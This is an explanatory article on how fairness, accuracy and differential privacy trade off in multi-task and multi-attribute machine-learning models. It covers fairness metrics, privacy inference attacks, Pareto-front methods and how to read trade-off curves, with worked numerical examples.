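# Trade-offs among fairness, accuracy and privacy in models that serve several tasks or demographic attributes

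## What do fairness, accuracy and privacy mean when one model does several jobs?

A multi-task model is a single machine-learning model trained to make several different predictions from the same input. In *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning*, a survey of the field since 1997, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2024) give the example of Face ID, which has to locate a face and identify its owner to unlock an iPhone. Developers build models this way to save computation and storage, and because labelled examples for one task often help the model with a related one. But because the tasks share a model, a change that makes it more accurate on one task, fairer to one group or more protective of one person's data can make it worse elsewhere. Any study of these trade-offs has to define accuracy, fairness and privacy, and researchers use the last two words in several ways.

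A model might receive a photograph of a face and predict whether the person is smiling, which age band they belong to and whether people would call them attractive. A shared encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a separate task head uses that list to make each prediction. The heads are usually tiny. In *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning*, Ban and Ji (2024) trained a network on face attributes with nine convolutional layers in the encoder and one linear layer for each task. Adding a prediction therefore requires only one more small layer, and the encoder contains almost everything the model has learned about faces.

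Each task has a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Training usually adjusts the model to reduce a weighted sum of these losses. Sometimes the encoder's numbers would have to move one way to reduce the smile loss and the opposite way to reduce the age loss. Ban and Ji explain that the task with the largest gradient (the strongest pull on the shared numbers) then tends to dominate the update, and the model does worse on the others. This is the simplest way one task can harm performance on another, and it can happen without any bias in the data.

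### What "several" can refer to

Much of the research uses CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as smiling, wavy hair or young. Ban and Ji treat these labels as 40 prediction tasks for one model. *Understanding and Improving Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses only two of them as tasks, "Attractive" and "Smiling", and compares the results for men and women. Gender is its only sensitive attribute, meaning a personal trait that should not lead to anyone being treated worse.

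A model can also have one task and several sensitive attributes. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), the task on CelebA is predicting the label "Attractive", and the sensitive attributes are gender and "Young". Two yes-or-no attributes produce four subgroups (older women, younger men and so on) and three produce eight, so the number of people in each subgroup shrinks quickly.

Third, the sensitive attributes may themselves be what the model predicts. FairFace and DeepFace, two widely used face-analysis tools, both predict age, race and gender. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) applied them to a very large image collection to study the demographics of the people in it. The model in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) has a shared encoder and four heads, which predict age, gender, income and number of children from data on how people move around. Accuracy conflicts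 directly with privacy in such a model, since a more accurate head discloses more about the person. Fairness is also a concern, because accuracy can differ between groups. *Unmasking LAION-5B* cites FairFace's own benchmark accuracy for guessing race as 93.7 per cent for White people and 75.4 per cent for everyone else.

Researchers choose whether a trait is a sensitive attribute or a prediction target. "Young" is a sensitive attribute in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, while in *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) it is a prediction target and the protected traits are sex, black hair and pale skin. A phrase like "multi-attribute fairness on CelebA" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows which labels are protected and which are predicted.

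### Accuracy and group fairness

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the true answer, and error is the share that do not. Measures of group fairness compare how a model treats groups of people who differ in a sensitive attribute. The usual example is a lender, and these invented figures are enough to compute all the common measures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
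| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the lender approves | 48 | 28 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the lender approves | 8 | 3 |

The lender decides correctly when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. It makes 48 + 32 = 80 correct decisions in group A and 28 + 57 = 85 in group B, so its overall accuracy is 82.5 per cent.

The demographic-parity gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which here are approvals. Group A's rate is 56 per cent and group B's is 31 per cent, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

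The true-positive-rate gap compares approval rates among people who would repay. The lender approves 48 of 60 in group A (80 per cent) and 28 of 40 in group B (70 per cent), a gap of 10 points. The false-positive-rate gap compares approval rates among people who would default. The lender approves 8 of 40 in group A (20 per cent) and 3 of 60 in group B (5 per cent), a gap of 15 points. A false positive benefits a loan applicant, but in a fraud detector it would be a wrongful accusation, so which group a gap harms depends on what a positive prediction leads to.

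Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds, which requires both of those last two gaps to be zero. This lender fails that test. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which covers only people with the good outcome, here those who would repay. (Wang and colleagues use the same name for equal false-positive rates, and they use the false-positive-rate gap.) Overall accuracy can completely hide a group's disadvantage. The lender is more accurate about group B than about group A, yet a creditworthy applicant would rather be in group A.

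Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity doesn't ensure fairness, because a lender could pick 56 people from group B by lottery and close the gap entirely, even though most of them would default. They also objected that it can rule out perfect predictions, which equalized odds always permits. A lender who foresaw every repayment would approve 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, a demographic-parity gap of 20 points. To equalize approval rates, that lender would have to make at least 20 mistakes per 200 applicants.

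But equalized odds assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) gives the example of a company whose past records mark competent people from one group as unsuitable hires. A model that copied these records exactly would satisfy equalized odds perfectly, but demographic parity would expose the bias. In the face model, whether someone is smiling is more or less visible in the photograph, but "attractive" is the labeller's opinion. If the labellers preferred young faces, a model could reproduce that preference exactly and still have no equalized-odds gap.

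A model with no gaps between groups can also be a bad model. If the lender refuses everyone, every gap vanishes but accuracy drops to 50 per cent. Levelling down is a less extreme version, which closes a gap by making the better-served group worse off. The lender could remove its true-positive-rate gap by refusing six more of group A's good borrowers, without helping anyone in group B. In *FairMT*, a method for training fair multi-task models, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) argue that standard penalties on gaps tend to level down. A gap should therefore be reported with an error rate, and preferably with each group's own rates.

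The age-band head has more than two possible answers. For such cases, *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) computes the difference between the groups for each answer and keeps the largest. That works for comparing men with women, but the measures break down if the sensitive attribute is age itself. A good age head has to give older and younger people different answers, so its demographic-parity gap by age should be large. Equalized odds by age has no meaning, because no one in the younger group has "older" as the true answer. Hiding the sensitive attribute from the model doesn't solve these problems either, because other features, including those of a face, usually reveal it. Hardt and colleagues call that approach "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for this reason.

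### Privacy

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data, such as whether engineers trained the face model on a particular photograph of Alice. The answer hardly matters if the training photographs show celebrities, but if they show patients of a particular clinic, it would disclose something about Alice's health.

Attribute inference means working out a person's sensitive attribute from a model's output or internal representation. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts eye colour from profile pictures, but whose internal representations also reveal ethnicity. The attacker runs other pictures of people with known ethnicities through the model and trains a small classifier to predict ethnicity from the resulting representations. The person whose ethnicity is inferred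 need not have been in the model's training data.

Task inference, an attack specific to multi-task models, tries to determine whether a whole task, or one person's set of data, was used to train the shared encoder. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* for two settings. In the first, each user is a task, as when an app personalizes photo tagging, and a successful attack reveals that a particular person's data was used in training. In the second, each task is a separate problem, such as detecting one facial attribute, and a successful attack reveals that the developers trained on that problem or on that kind of data.

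Differential privacy is the main formal defence. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a trained model reveals. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ in one record. (Some authors add or remove a record, others swap one for another.) A randomized training procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

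The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When δ is zero, the rule limits membership inference. Someone who starts at even odds that Alice's record was in the data, and then studies the model, can rationally change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the probability can rise from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent, and at ε = 1 to about 73 per cent. At ε = 10 the cap is above 99.99 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing, although an actual attack may be much less successful than the cap allows.

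Random noise provides the guarantee. To publish the number of approvals in group B, which is 31, a lender can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The published figure is off by 1 on average at ε = 1, and by 10, about a third of the true count, at ε = 0.1. To train a neural network privately, engineers usually use DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on every training step and then adds noise. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) explains that two analyses of the same data with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined budget of ε₁ + ε₂.

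The definition leaves the choice of ε open. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, said in 2025 that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

Differential privacy also protects very unequally against the three kinds of inference. It is well suited to membership inference. It offers much less against task inference if the budget applies to single records, because the cap loosens with every record a person contributed. Twenty photographs of Alice turn e^ε into e^(20ε). It does nothing to stop someone from running a new photograph through the encoder and inferring the person's sex or ethnicity, since that person's data played no part in training. Watson traces this limit to a goal set in 1977 by the statistician Tore Dalenius, who wanted published statistics to reveal nothing about an individual that one couldn't learn without them. Cynthia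 Dwork later proved that no useful release can meet that standard. Differential privacy makes the narrower guarantee that taking part adds little risk.

### Domination and the Pareto front

*Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), gives the standard way to compare models on several quantities, in which one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every quantity and strictly better on at least one. Suppose model P has an error of 10 per cent and a gap of 12 points, Q has 12 per cent and 5 points, and R has 13 per cent and 8 points, where lower is better for both. Q dominates R, so nobody who cares only about these two quantities has a reason to use R. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so choosing between them means deciding how many points of gap a percentage point of error is worth.

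The Pareto front is the set of models that no possible model dominates. On the front, improving one quantity worsens at least one other. Chen and colleagues use "front" only for the scores and call the models the Pareto set, but many authors use one word for both. Researchers can't train every possible model, so they plot a trade-off curve, which estimates the front from the models they did train.

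For a single task with one error and one gap, the curve can be drawn in two dimensions. T tasks have T errors and T gaps, or 2T quantities, which is six for the face model and 80 for a model that predicts all 40 CelebA labels. Wang and colleagues note the same doubling in their two-task models, where each task has a fairness goal as well as an accuracy goal. These counts assume one sensitive attribute and one kind of gap. If the face model must be fair by both sex and race, it has three errors and six gaps, and a privacy budget would bring the total to ten quantities.

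With this many quantities, domination is much less useful for comparing models. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a given model would beat another on all six quantities only once in 64 tries, and on all 80 practically never. Nearly every model is then on the trade-off curve, so being on it is only weak evidence that a model is good.

In practice, researchers study only part of this problem. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness across tasks but not privacy. Abascal and colleagues measured how much information multi-task models leak but not gaps between demographic groups. Say and colleagues measured fairness, accuracy and privacy together, but only for a classifier with a single job.

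### Two ambiguous words

In much of the multi-task literature, "fairness" means fairness between tasks, not between groups of people. Ban and Ji's training method, FairGrad, borrows the idea from communication networks, where engineers divide bandwidth so that no user gets too little. FairGrad treats the tasks as users and each task's loss reduction at a training step as its bandwidth. One setting gives priority to whichever task is progressing most slowly. Ban and Ji tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of face images, and reported scores that summarize performance over its 40 tasks. A model could make equal progress on all 40 and still perform much worse on every one of them for older women than for other people.

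Another method, by Maheshwari and Perrot, is also called FairGrad and also changes weights during training. It raises the weight of training examples from disadvantaged groups and lowers the weight of those from advantaged groups, so it aims for fairness between people.

The abbreviation "DP" can mean either differential privacy or demographic parity. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) use it for differential privacy in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, and so do Watson and NIST. Hu and colleagues use it for demographic parity. Say and colleagues work on both at once and named their algorithm DP2DP. In "DP-SGD" the letters always stand for differential privacy, while a "ΔDP" column in a results table is normally a demographic-parity gap. "EO" is also ambiguous. It means equal opportunity in *FairMT* and equalized odds in *SHaSaM* (2026), a study of face attributes,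 so "EO" scores from two papers can measure different things even on the same dataset.

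## How is a trade-off curve drawn, and what can be read from it?

Each point on a trade-off curve represents a model that someone trained and tested. Where the points fall depends on how strongly the goals conflict and on how the researchers produced the models. Some procedures never reach parts of the Pareto front, however long they run. Procedures also differ greatly in how much computation they need.

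### Sweeping the weights of a weighted sum

The commonest procedure is to pick a weight w between 0 and 1, train a model to minimize

w × error + (1 − w) × gap,

and repeat with other weights. Each run yields one point. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that almost all methods that build fairness into training work this way, because they add a penalty for unfairness to the loss and the size of the penalty acts as the weight.

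A single run takes no more computation than ordinary training, but the number of runs rises steeply with the number of quantities being traded off. If the weights must sum to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, two quantities need 11 runs, the face model's six need 3,003, and the full CelebA model's 80 need about five trillion. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues call this growth exponential in *Learning the Pareto Front with Hypernetworks* (2020). In practice, researchers vary one or two weights and fix the rest, so they explore only a small part of the front.

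Weighted sums can also miss some trade-offs. Suppose only three models are possible. The last three columns give each model's weighted sum at three settings of w, and minimizing the sum selects the model with the lowest value in each column.

| Model | Error | Gap | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.148 | 0.152 | 0.156 |
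| C | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.104 | 0.136 | 0.168 |

None of the three dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But A beats B whenever w is above 0.5, and C beats B whenever w is below about 0.71. Together those ranges cover every possible weight, so a sweep of weights would never produce B, even though a lender that could tolerate neither A's gap nor C's error would want it.

On a plot of error against gap, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and minimizing the sum moves that line towards the origin until it touches the last available model. At B's error of 0.16, the straight line from A to C has a gap of 0.104, which is below B's gap of 0.14. Whatever the weights, A or C therefore has a lower weighted sum than B, so minimizing the sum never selects B.

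A deployer can reach that point on the line without a new model by using C for a random 60 per cent of people and A for the rest. This gives an expected error of 0.16 and a gap of at most 0.104, which is better than B. So missing B matters only to someone who refuses to choose between models at random. Many would refuse, since two identical loan applicants could get different answers.

To fix this, Wei and Niethammer use an older technique called Chebyshev scalarization. It measures how far a model falls short of the best achievable value on each quantity, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and minimizes the larger of the two products. The best error here is 0.10 and the best gap is 0.04, so B falls short by 0.06 and 0.10. At w = 0.6 the products are 0.036 and 0.040, so B scores 0.040. A scores 0.064 and C scores 0.060, so B has the lowest score, as it does at any weight between 0.5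 and about 0.73. In theory, each point on the front can be picked out by some weight. In their survey of multi-objective training, Chen and colleagues note that taking the larger of two numbers isn't smooth, which slows training down. Smoothed versions exist.

Wei and Niethammer tested the remedy on accuracy and fairness (not privacy), using US census data on income and ProPublica's data on reoffending. For each curve, they trained networks at 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data. Training these 1,500 networks took about half an hour each, or about 750 machine-hours in total. After they discarded dominated networks, 44 remained for income and gender, 33 for income and race, and 89 for reoffending and race. An adversarial method, which is a kind of weighted sum, left 13, 9 and 27, in the same order.

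That is weak evidence for Chebyshev scalarization itself, because the count used a causal measure of unfairness that Wei and Niethammer's networks had trained on and the adversarial networks had not. A large count isn't clearly good either, since a method that found one model better than all the others would have a count of 1. They also report that their method still produced many dominated networks, probably because training a neural network never finds the exact minimum.

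It is unclear how often this limitation of weighted sums matters in practice. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a proof that weighted sums can't in general trace the whole front, but also cites experiments in which fixed weights matched or beat more elaborate schemes. A method that can in theory reach every point on the front may therefore still train worse models than a weighted sum.

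### Sweeping a limit

Researchers can cap the gap instead of penalizing it. They look for the most accurate model whose gap is at most δ, and then vary δ. With a cap of 0.15, A's gap is too large and B has a lower error than C, so the method selects B. This method can reach every point on the trade-off curve, but it usually needs a full training run for each cap.

For a single yes-or-no task, FairBayes needs much less computation. This existing method, described in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), trains one model to estimate probabilities and then adjusts only the cut-offs. Without a cap on the demographic-parity gap, a lender would approve anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above one half. To shrink the gap, FairBayes raises the cut-off for the group with more approvals to 1/2 + t/(2p) and lowers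 the other group's to 1/2 − t/(2q), where p and q are the two groups' respective shares of the population. If the groups are equal in size and t is 0.05, the cut-offs are 0.55 and 0.45. If the sizes differ, the smaller group's cut-off moves further, because each changed decision there has a larger effect on the approval rate. FairBayes finds the smallest t that keeps the gap within the cap by repeated halving, which takes seconds and requires no new training run.

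However, the lender must know every applicant's group when it decides. The curve may also fall short of the front. Sakata and Fukuchi cite a proof that adjusting a finished model can't always reach the best accuracy under equalized odds. Their method trains the representation so that later changes to the cut-offs reduce accuracy less. It works for one binary sensitive attribute and one binary label, and they say that handling several attributes would need substantial further work.

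A sweep can also cap the privacy budget. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) describes a system that trains models at various ε values and fairness limits, then scores each one on accuracy, privacy and fairness. With five values of ε, five fairness limits and ten repeats of each combination, a sweep requires 250 models. Privacy budgets add up, so publishing four models trained on the same data at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 gives a combined budget of 15. A developer who publishes only the best of the four still uses more than that model's own ε if the choice depended on private records.

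### Following a direction that improves every loss

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses the weights on the losses itself, so the user doesn't have to. At every training step it computes a separate gradient for each loss and looks for a single update that reduces all of them. Suppose the shared encoder had two adjustable numbers, and the gradients were (1, 0) for the smile loss and (−1, 2) for the age loss. The plain average is (0, 1). Stepping against it reduces the age loss at a rate of 2 and leaves the smile loss unchanged. MGDA finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which here puts 0.75 on smile and 0.25 on age and gives (0.5, 0.5). Stepping against that reduces both losses at a rate of 0.5.

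Training stops making progress when the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero, because no small step then improves every loss. Such a model is called Pareto stationary. If the losses are smooth, every model on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary model is guaranteed to be on the front only under special conditions, such as when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural network losses aren't convex, so a quite different model may dominate a Pareto-stationary one.

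Each step needs one backward pass (the computation that yields a gradient) per loss, plus memory for all the gradients, so 40 tasks need 40 backward passes where a weighted sum needs one. Chen and colleagues describe shortcuts, such as computing gradients only for the representation, but warn that these often reduce performance. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2023) note in *Pareto Manifold Learning* that MGDA also favours the task with the smallest gradient, as in the example above. On CelebA's 40 tasks, Ban and Ji found that MGDA performed worst of twelve methods. Its average task performance was 14.85 per cent worse than that of separate single-task models, compared with 4.15 per cent worse for an equally weighted sum.

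MGDA also yields one model per run, at a point on the curve that the user can't choose. *Multi-objective Deep Learning* (2024) suggests restarting it from many random starting points, but the resulting models may still cluster together. Variants such as Exact Pareto Optimal search (EPO) let the user specify a preferred ratio between the losses and steer each run towards the point on the curve with that ratio, but each point still requires its own run.

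### Training one model that yields the whole curve

Navon and colleagues avoid separate runs with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs all the parameters of another network. Its input is a preference, such as 70 per cent accuracy and 30 per cent fairness. At each training step, the hypernetwork generates a model for a random preference and is updated to reduce that model's weighted loss. After training, a user can enter any preference and get a model at once. Navon and colleagues tested this on problems that included multi-task prediction and fairness, though not privacy, and report that it was 10 to 50 times faster than training the models separately.

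Unless it produces the parameters in chunks, the hypernetwork needs one output for every parameter of the model it generates, so it is often much larger than that model. A smaller alternative is to feed the preference into the model itself, though Sakata and Fukuchi note that one such design, YOTO ("you only train once"), typically has to be about twice as wide to match separately trained models.

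Dimitriadis and colleagues store a full set of network parameters for each task and blend them. If three tasks are weighted 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, each parameter of the blended network is 0.6 times its value in the first set plus 0.2 times its value in each of the others. The same weights apply to the task losses during training, which ties each set to its task. The method relies on a conjecture that good models for different trade-offs lie along straight paths, so that a blend of two good networks is also good. Their experiments on images and tabular data support this, but they measured performance across tasks, not fairness between groups or privacy. A later variant stores only one full copy of the network plus a small correction for each goal, and works with as many as 40 goals.

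Most of these methods train on weighted sums, so they too can miss parts of the trade-off curve. In the three-model example, the best answer jumps from C to A at a weight of about 0.62. A network whose output changes smoothly with the preference can't reproduce that jump, so it would produce models between C and A that aren't the best choice at any weight. Navon and colleagues also trained a version that uses EPO instead of a weighted sum, which avoids the problem but runs more slowly.

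### Reading the points

The axes should show the error and the gap that each model achieved, not the weight that produced it. In the three-model example, every weight below 0.62 gives C and every weight above it gives A, so raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.9 changes nothing. Wei and Niethammer similarly found that many different weights led to nearly identical networks and that evenly spaced weights gave clumps of points, so they spaced theirs on a logarithmic scale. Training also usually applies the weight to a smooth approximation of the gap, because the gap itself counts yes-or-no decisions and changes in jumps.

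Epsilon (ε) is a guaranteed limit on privacy loss that the developer chooses, and it holds whatever happens in training. The quantities plotted against it, such as accuracy, are measured and carry sampling error.

A trade-off plot should include points that another model dominates, but the final choice should exclude them. *FairPOT* (2025), a method for balancing ranking accuracy against fairness, has some settings that do worse on both than the unadjusted model. It plots those settings for completeness and excludes them from the final choice. Dominated points show how erratic a method is, and deleting them without saying so makes the method look steadier.

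Gaps measured on small samples are noisy. With 100 applicants in each group, the lender's 25-point demographic-parity gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so another sample of 200 could easily give a gap of 18 or 32 points. Training is also random, and the same procedure gives different networks when run with different random seeds. A curve drawn from one run per setting may get its shape from chance, so each point should be an average over repeated runs, with the spread shown.

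Luck distorts a trade-off curve most when researchers choose the best points and report their scores from the same data. Among many equally good models, the one with the smallest measured gap is mostly the one with the luckiest measurement. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) uses a sound procedure to avoid this. For each random seed, it keeps the classifiers that no other classifier dominates on validation data, scores them on separate test data, and averages the results over the seeds. The test scores may no longer form a neat front, but the selection has not biased them. Wei and Niethammer instead discarded dominated networks according to test scores, pooled across 100 different splits. Their final front contains only the most favourable of 1,500 points, so a network picked from it would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

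### Comparing whole curves

When two curves cross, neither method is better everywhere. Hypervolume reduces each curve to one number, so the two can still be compared. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than every model on every goal, then measures the area (or volume, with more than two goals) between that point and the curve. This region contains every outcome that some model on the curve matches or beats, so a larger hypervolume is better.

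With a reference point at an error of 0.30 and a gap of 0.30, models A, B and C contribute, from left to right, 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.0060, 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.0064 and 0.10 × 0.26 = 0.0260, for a hypervolume of 0.0384. Without B it would be 0.0360, so a model that fills a dent in the curve does increase the hypervolume.

The result depends on the reference point. A method that found only A would score 0.020, and one that found only C would score 0.026. Moving the reference point to an error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.50 changes the scores to 0.045 and 0.023, which reverses the order. Navon and colleagues chose a different reference point for each experiment, so their scores can be compared only within an experiment. Sakata and Fukuchi recomputed their scores with other reference points and found that the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same.

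A method with a few excellent models and many bad ones can also have a high hypervolume. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore also report inverted hypervolume, which is measured outward from the ideal corner and grows when a method produces poor points. On UTKFace, a face photograph dataset, a method called FairBiNN had a better hypervolume than theirs (0.888 against 0.858) but a much worse inverted hypervolume (0.258 against 0.101, where lower is better). On COMPAS, the reoffending data, FairBiNN's hypervolume was higher by 0.841 to 0.816, but the standard deviations over five runs were 0.074 and 0.038, so the difference could be chance.

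### Does the method beat a trivial one?

Almost any method can make a model fairer by making it less accurate. Fairea, a benchmarking tool from 2021, uses this effect as a baseline. It takes the original model and replaces a random 10 per cent of its predictions with the more common answer in the data, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent, when everyone gets the same answer and every gap between groups is zero. A line through these points shows how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in fairness when predictions are simply replaced at random, and a serious method should lose less.

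For the lender, the line runs from 82.5 per cent accuracy and a 25-point gap to 50 per cent accuracy and no gap, the result of refusing everyone. Replacing a tenth of its decisions with refusals therefore lowers accuracy by 3.25 points and the gap by 2.5 points. At a 15-point gap, the baseline's accuracy is 69.5 per cent, so a method with the same gap improves on the baseline only if its accuracy is higher than that.

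Fairea sorts methods into five levels: win-win (fairness and accuracy both improve), good trade-off (fairness improves and accuracy falls, but the result is above the baseline), poor trade-off (the same, but below the baseline), inverted (accuracy improves and fairness falls) and lose-lose (both fall). *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) applied Fairea to 11 methods on five tabular datasets, with 20 runs for each experiment. When the methods had to protect two attributes at once, they beat the baseline in 52.4 per cent of cases on average (range 9.0 to 81.2 per cent) and worsened both fairness and performance in 18.4 per cent. A newer method, from *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024), beat the baseline in 87.7 per cent of cases.

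However, a method can beat the baseline by levelling down. If the lender levelled down by refusing six more of group A's good borrowers, its accuracy would be 79.5 per cent and its demographic-parity gap 19 points. The baseline's accuracy at that gap is 74.7 per cent, so Fairea would class this as a good trade-off. Comparing a method with the baseline can show that it loses accuracy needlessly, but not that it levels down.

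A curve can also be compared with the best one that any classifier could achieve on the data. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates that best curve and compares several methods with it. Many of them had error rates well above the lowest possible, even where the fairness limit was too loose to require any change. The method causes this loss of accuracy, but a reader who saw only the method's curve could wrongly attribute the loss to fairness. A simpler check is to plot the ordinary model, trained with no fairness goal, beside the curve's most accurate end.

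### What averages leave out

Each point on a two-dimensional plot shows only two numbers, so researchers average a multi-task model's errors and fairness gaps over its tasks. Ban and Ji summarize the 40 CelebA tasks by each method's average rank and its average percentage performance loss relative to single-task models, which was 0.37 per cent for their own method. A model could have that average loss if it did slightly worse on every task, or if it matched the single-task models on 39 tasks and did 14.8 per cent worse on the fortieth. Wang, Wang and colleagues' measures for fairness in multi-task models, the average relative fairness gap (ARFG) and average relative error (ARE), summarize tasks in the same way.

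Averaging is a weighted sum with equal weights, and it changes which models stay on the trade-off curve. If one model dominates another on all six quantities of the face model, it also dominates on average error and average gap. But a model that is dominated on the averages can still be the best available for detecting smiles in older women, and a plot of the averages would not show this.

Averaging over groups causes the same problem. Wang and Chen score models on prediction error, disparity between groups, and how fairly decisions based on the predictions distribute a resource. They measure disparity as the average distance of each group's error from the mean across groups. Suppose one model has an error of 0.10 for nine groups and 0.20 for a tenth, while another has 0.092 for five groups and 0.128 for the other five. Both have a mean error of 0.11 and a disparity of 0.018, so they occupy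 the same point on the plot, but the worst-off group's error is 0.20 in the first model and 0.128 in the second.

Plotting only error and fairness gap also misleads because it leaves out privacy. On such a plot, a model with 14 per cent error and an 8-point gap looks dominated by one with 12 per cent error and a 6-point gap. But if the first has ε = 1 and the second ε = 8, neither dominates, because the first gives stronger privacy and may be the only acceptable one for medical records. Error and gap should be compared at a fixed ε, with a separate curve for each privacy budget.

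The accuracy axis can also hide losses when one outcome is rare. In the experiments by Chen, Sarro and colleagues, the favourable outcome made up less than a quarter of the records in four of the five datasets. A method called Prejudice Remover, applied to protect two attributes, reduced accuracy by only 1.6 per cent but reduced the F1-score, which here weights both outcomes equally, by 10.4 per cent.

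## What does training tasks together do to fairness?

Developers who train tasks together often judge the result by accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues at Google also measured the gap in false-positive rates between men and women. In their survey, Yu and colleagues credit Wang's team with pioneering the study of fairness-accuracy trade-offs in multi-task learning.

### Separate and joint training compared

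On CelebA, Wang and colleagues used the tasks "Attractive" and "Smiling". On UCI-Adult, a table of about 48,000 people from the 1994 US census, the tasks were predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether they had any capital gains. For each dataset they trained one model per task and one joint model. Each single-task model had the joint model's architecture without the other task's head, so the encoder was the same size in every model. They weighted both losses equally in the joint model and applied no fairness method to any model. Each figure below is an average over 100 runs, with errors in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

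| Task | Error, separate | Error, joint | Gap, separate | Gap, joint | Relative change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: Attractive | 20.30 | 20.35 | 27.16 | 28.46 | +4.78% |
| CelebA: Smiling | 7.84 | 7.83 | 1.45 | 1.37 | −5.39% |
| Adult: income | 16.59 | 16.56 | 12.00 | 12.05 | +0.34% |
| Adult: capital gains | 13.13 | 12.99 | 6.61 | 7.38 | +11.60% |

Joint training hardly changed the errors, but it changed the fairness gaps more, widening some and narrowing others. The capital-gains task is the most worrying because its error fell by 1.10 per cent while its gap grew by 11.60 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have counted the result as a success.

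Wang and colleagues tested the differences at the 95 per cent confidence level. In their discussion, they call only the widening of the capital-gains gap significant.

The two CelebA gaps changed by about the same relative amount in opposite directions, but the absolute changes were very different. The "Smiling" gap narrowed by 0.08 points, equivalent to changing eight predictions per 10,000 unsmiling people in one group. The "Attractive" gap widened by 1.3 points, or 130 predictions per 10,000. Even that is small beside the 27-point gap that the single-task model already had, so most of the unfairness in these models existed before joint training.

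### Accurate runs and fair runs

Wang and colleagues also trained the Adult model another 10,000 times with different weights on the two losses, instead of weighting them equally. They compared the runs that were Pareto optimal for accuracy with the fairness front, the runs with the best combinations of the two fairness gaps. The accuracy-optimal runs lay far from that front, so the most accurate joint models were not the fairest, whatever the relative importance of the tasks.

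However, the fairness front in this comparison ignores accuracy. A model that never predicts a capital gain has no gap on that task, so it could be on that front even though it is useless. Near the ends of the weight range, one of the two tasks gets almost no training, so its gap could be large or small. The experiment is good evidence that low error doesn't bring small gaps, but much weaker evidence that some other run was both accurate and fair, because that would require comparing both tasks' errors and gaps at once.

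### Two summary scores

Averaging raw gaps over tasks lets the task with the widest gap dominate the result. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each task's gap by the gap of a single-task model with the same architecture and no fairness treatment, and do the same for errors. For T tasks, the average relative fairness gap (ARFG) and average relative error (ARE) are

ARFG = (1/T) · Σ (joint gap on task t ÷ single-task gap on task t)

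ARE = (1/T) · Σ (joint error on task t ÷ single-task error on task t).

A score below 1 means joint training did better than separate training on average, and a score above 1 means it did worse.

Wang and colleagues give an example of two tasks with single-task errors of 0.40 and 0.04. One joint model has errors of 0.40 and 0.02, and another has errors of 0.38 and 0.04, so both average 0.21. The first has an ARE of (0.40/0.40 + 0.02/0.04)/2 = 0.75, and the second has an ARE of (0.38/0.40 + 0.04/0.04)/2 = 0.975. Wang and colleagues prefer the first model because it halves the second task's error, while the other model cuts the first task's error by only 5 per cent.

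That preference is debatable, because each model avoids 20 mistakes per 1,000 people, and the two are equally good if all mistakes are equally serious. Relative scores give more weight to improvements on tasks where the error rate was already low.

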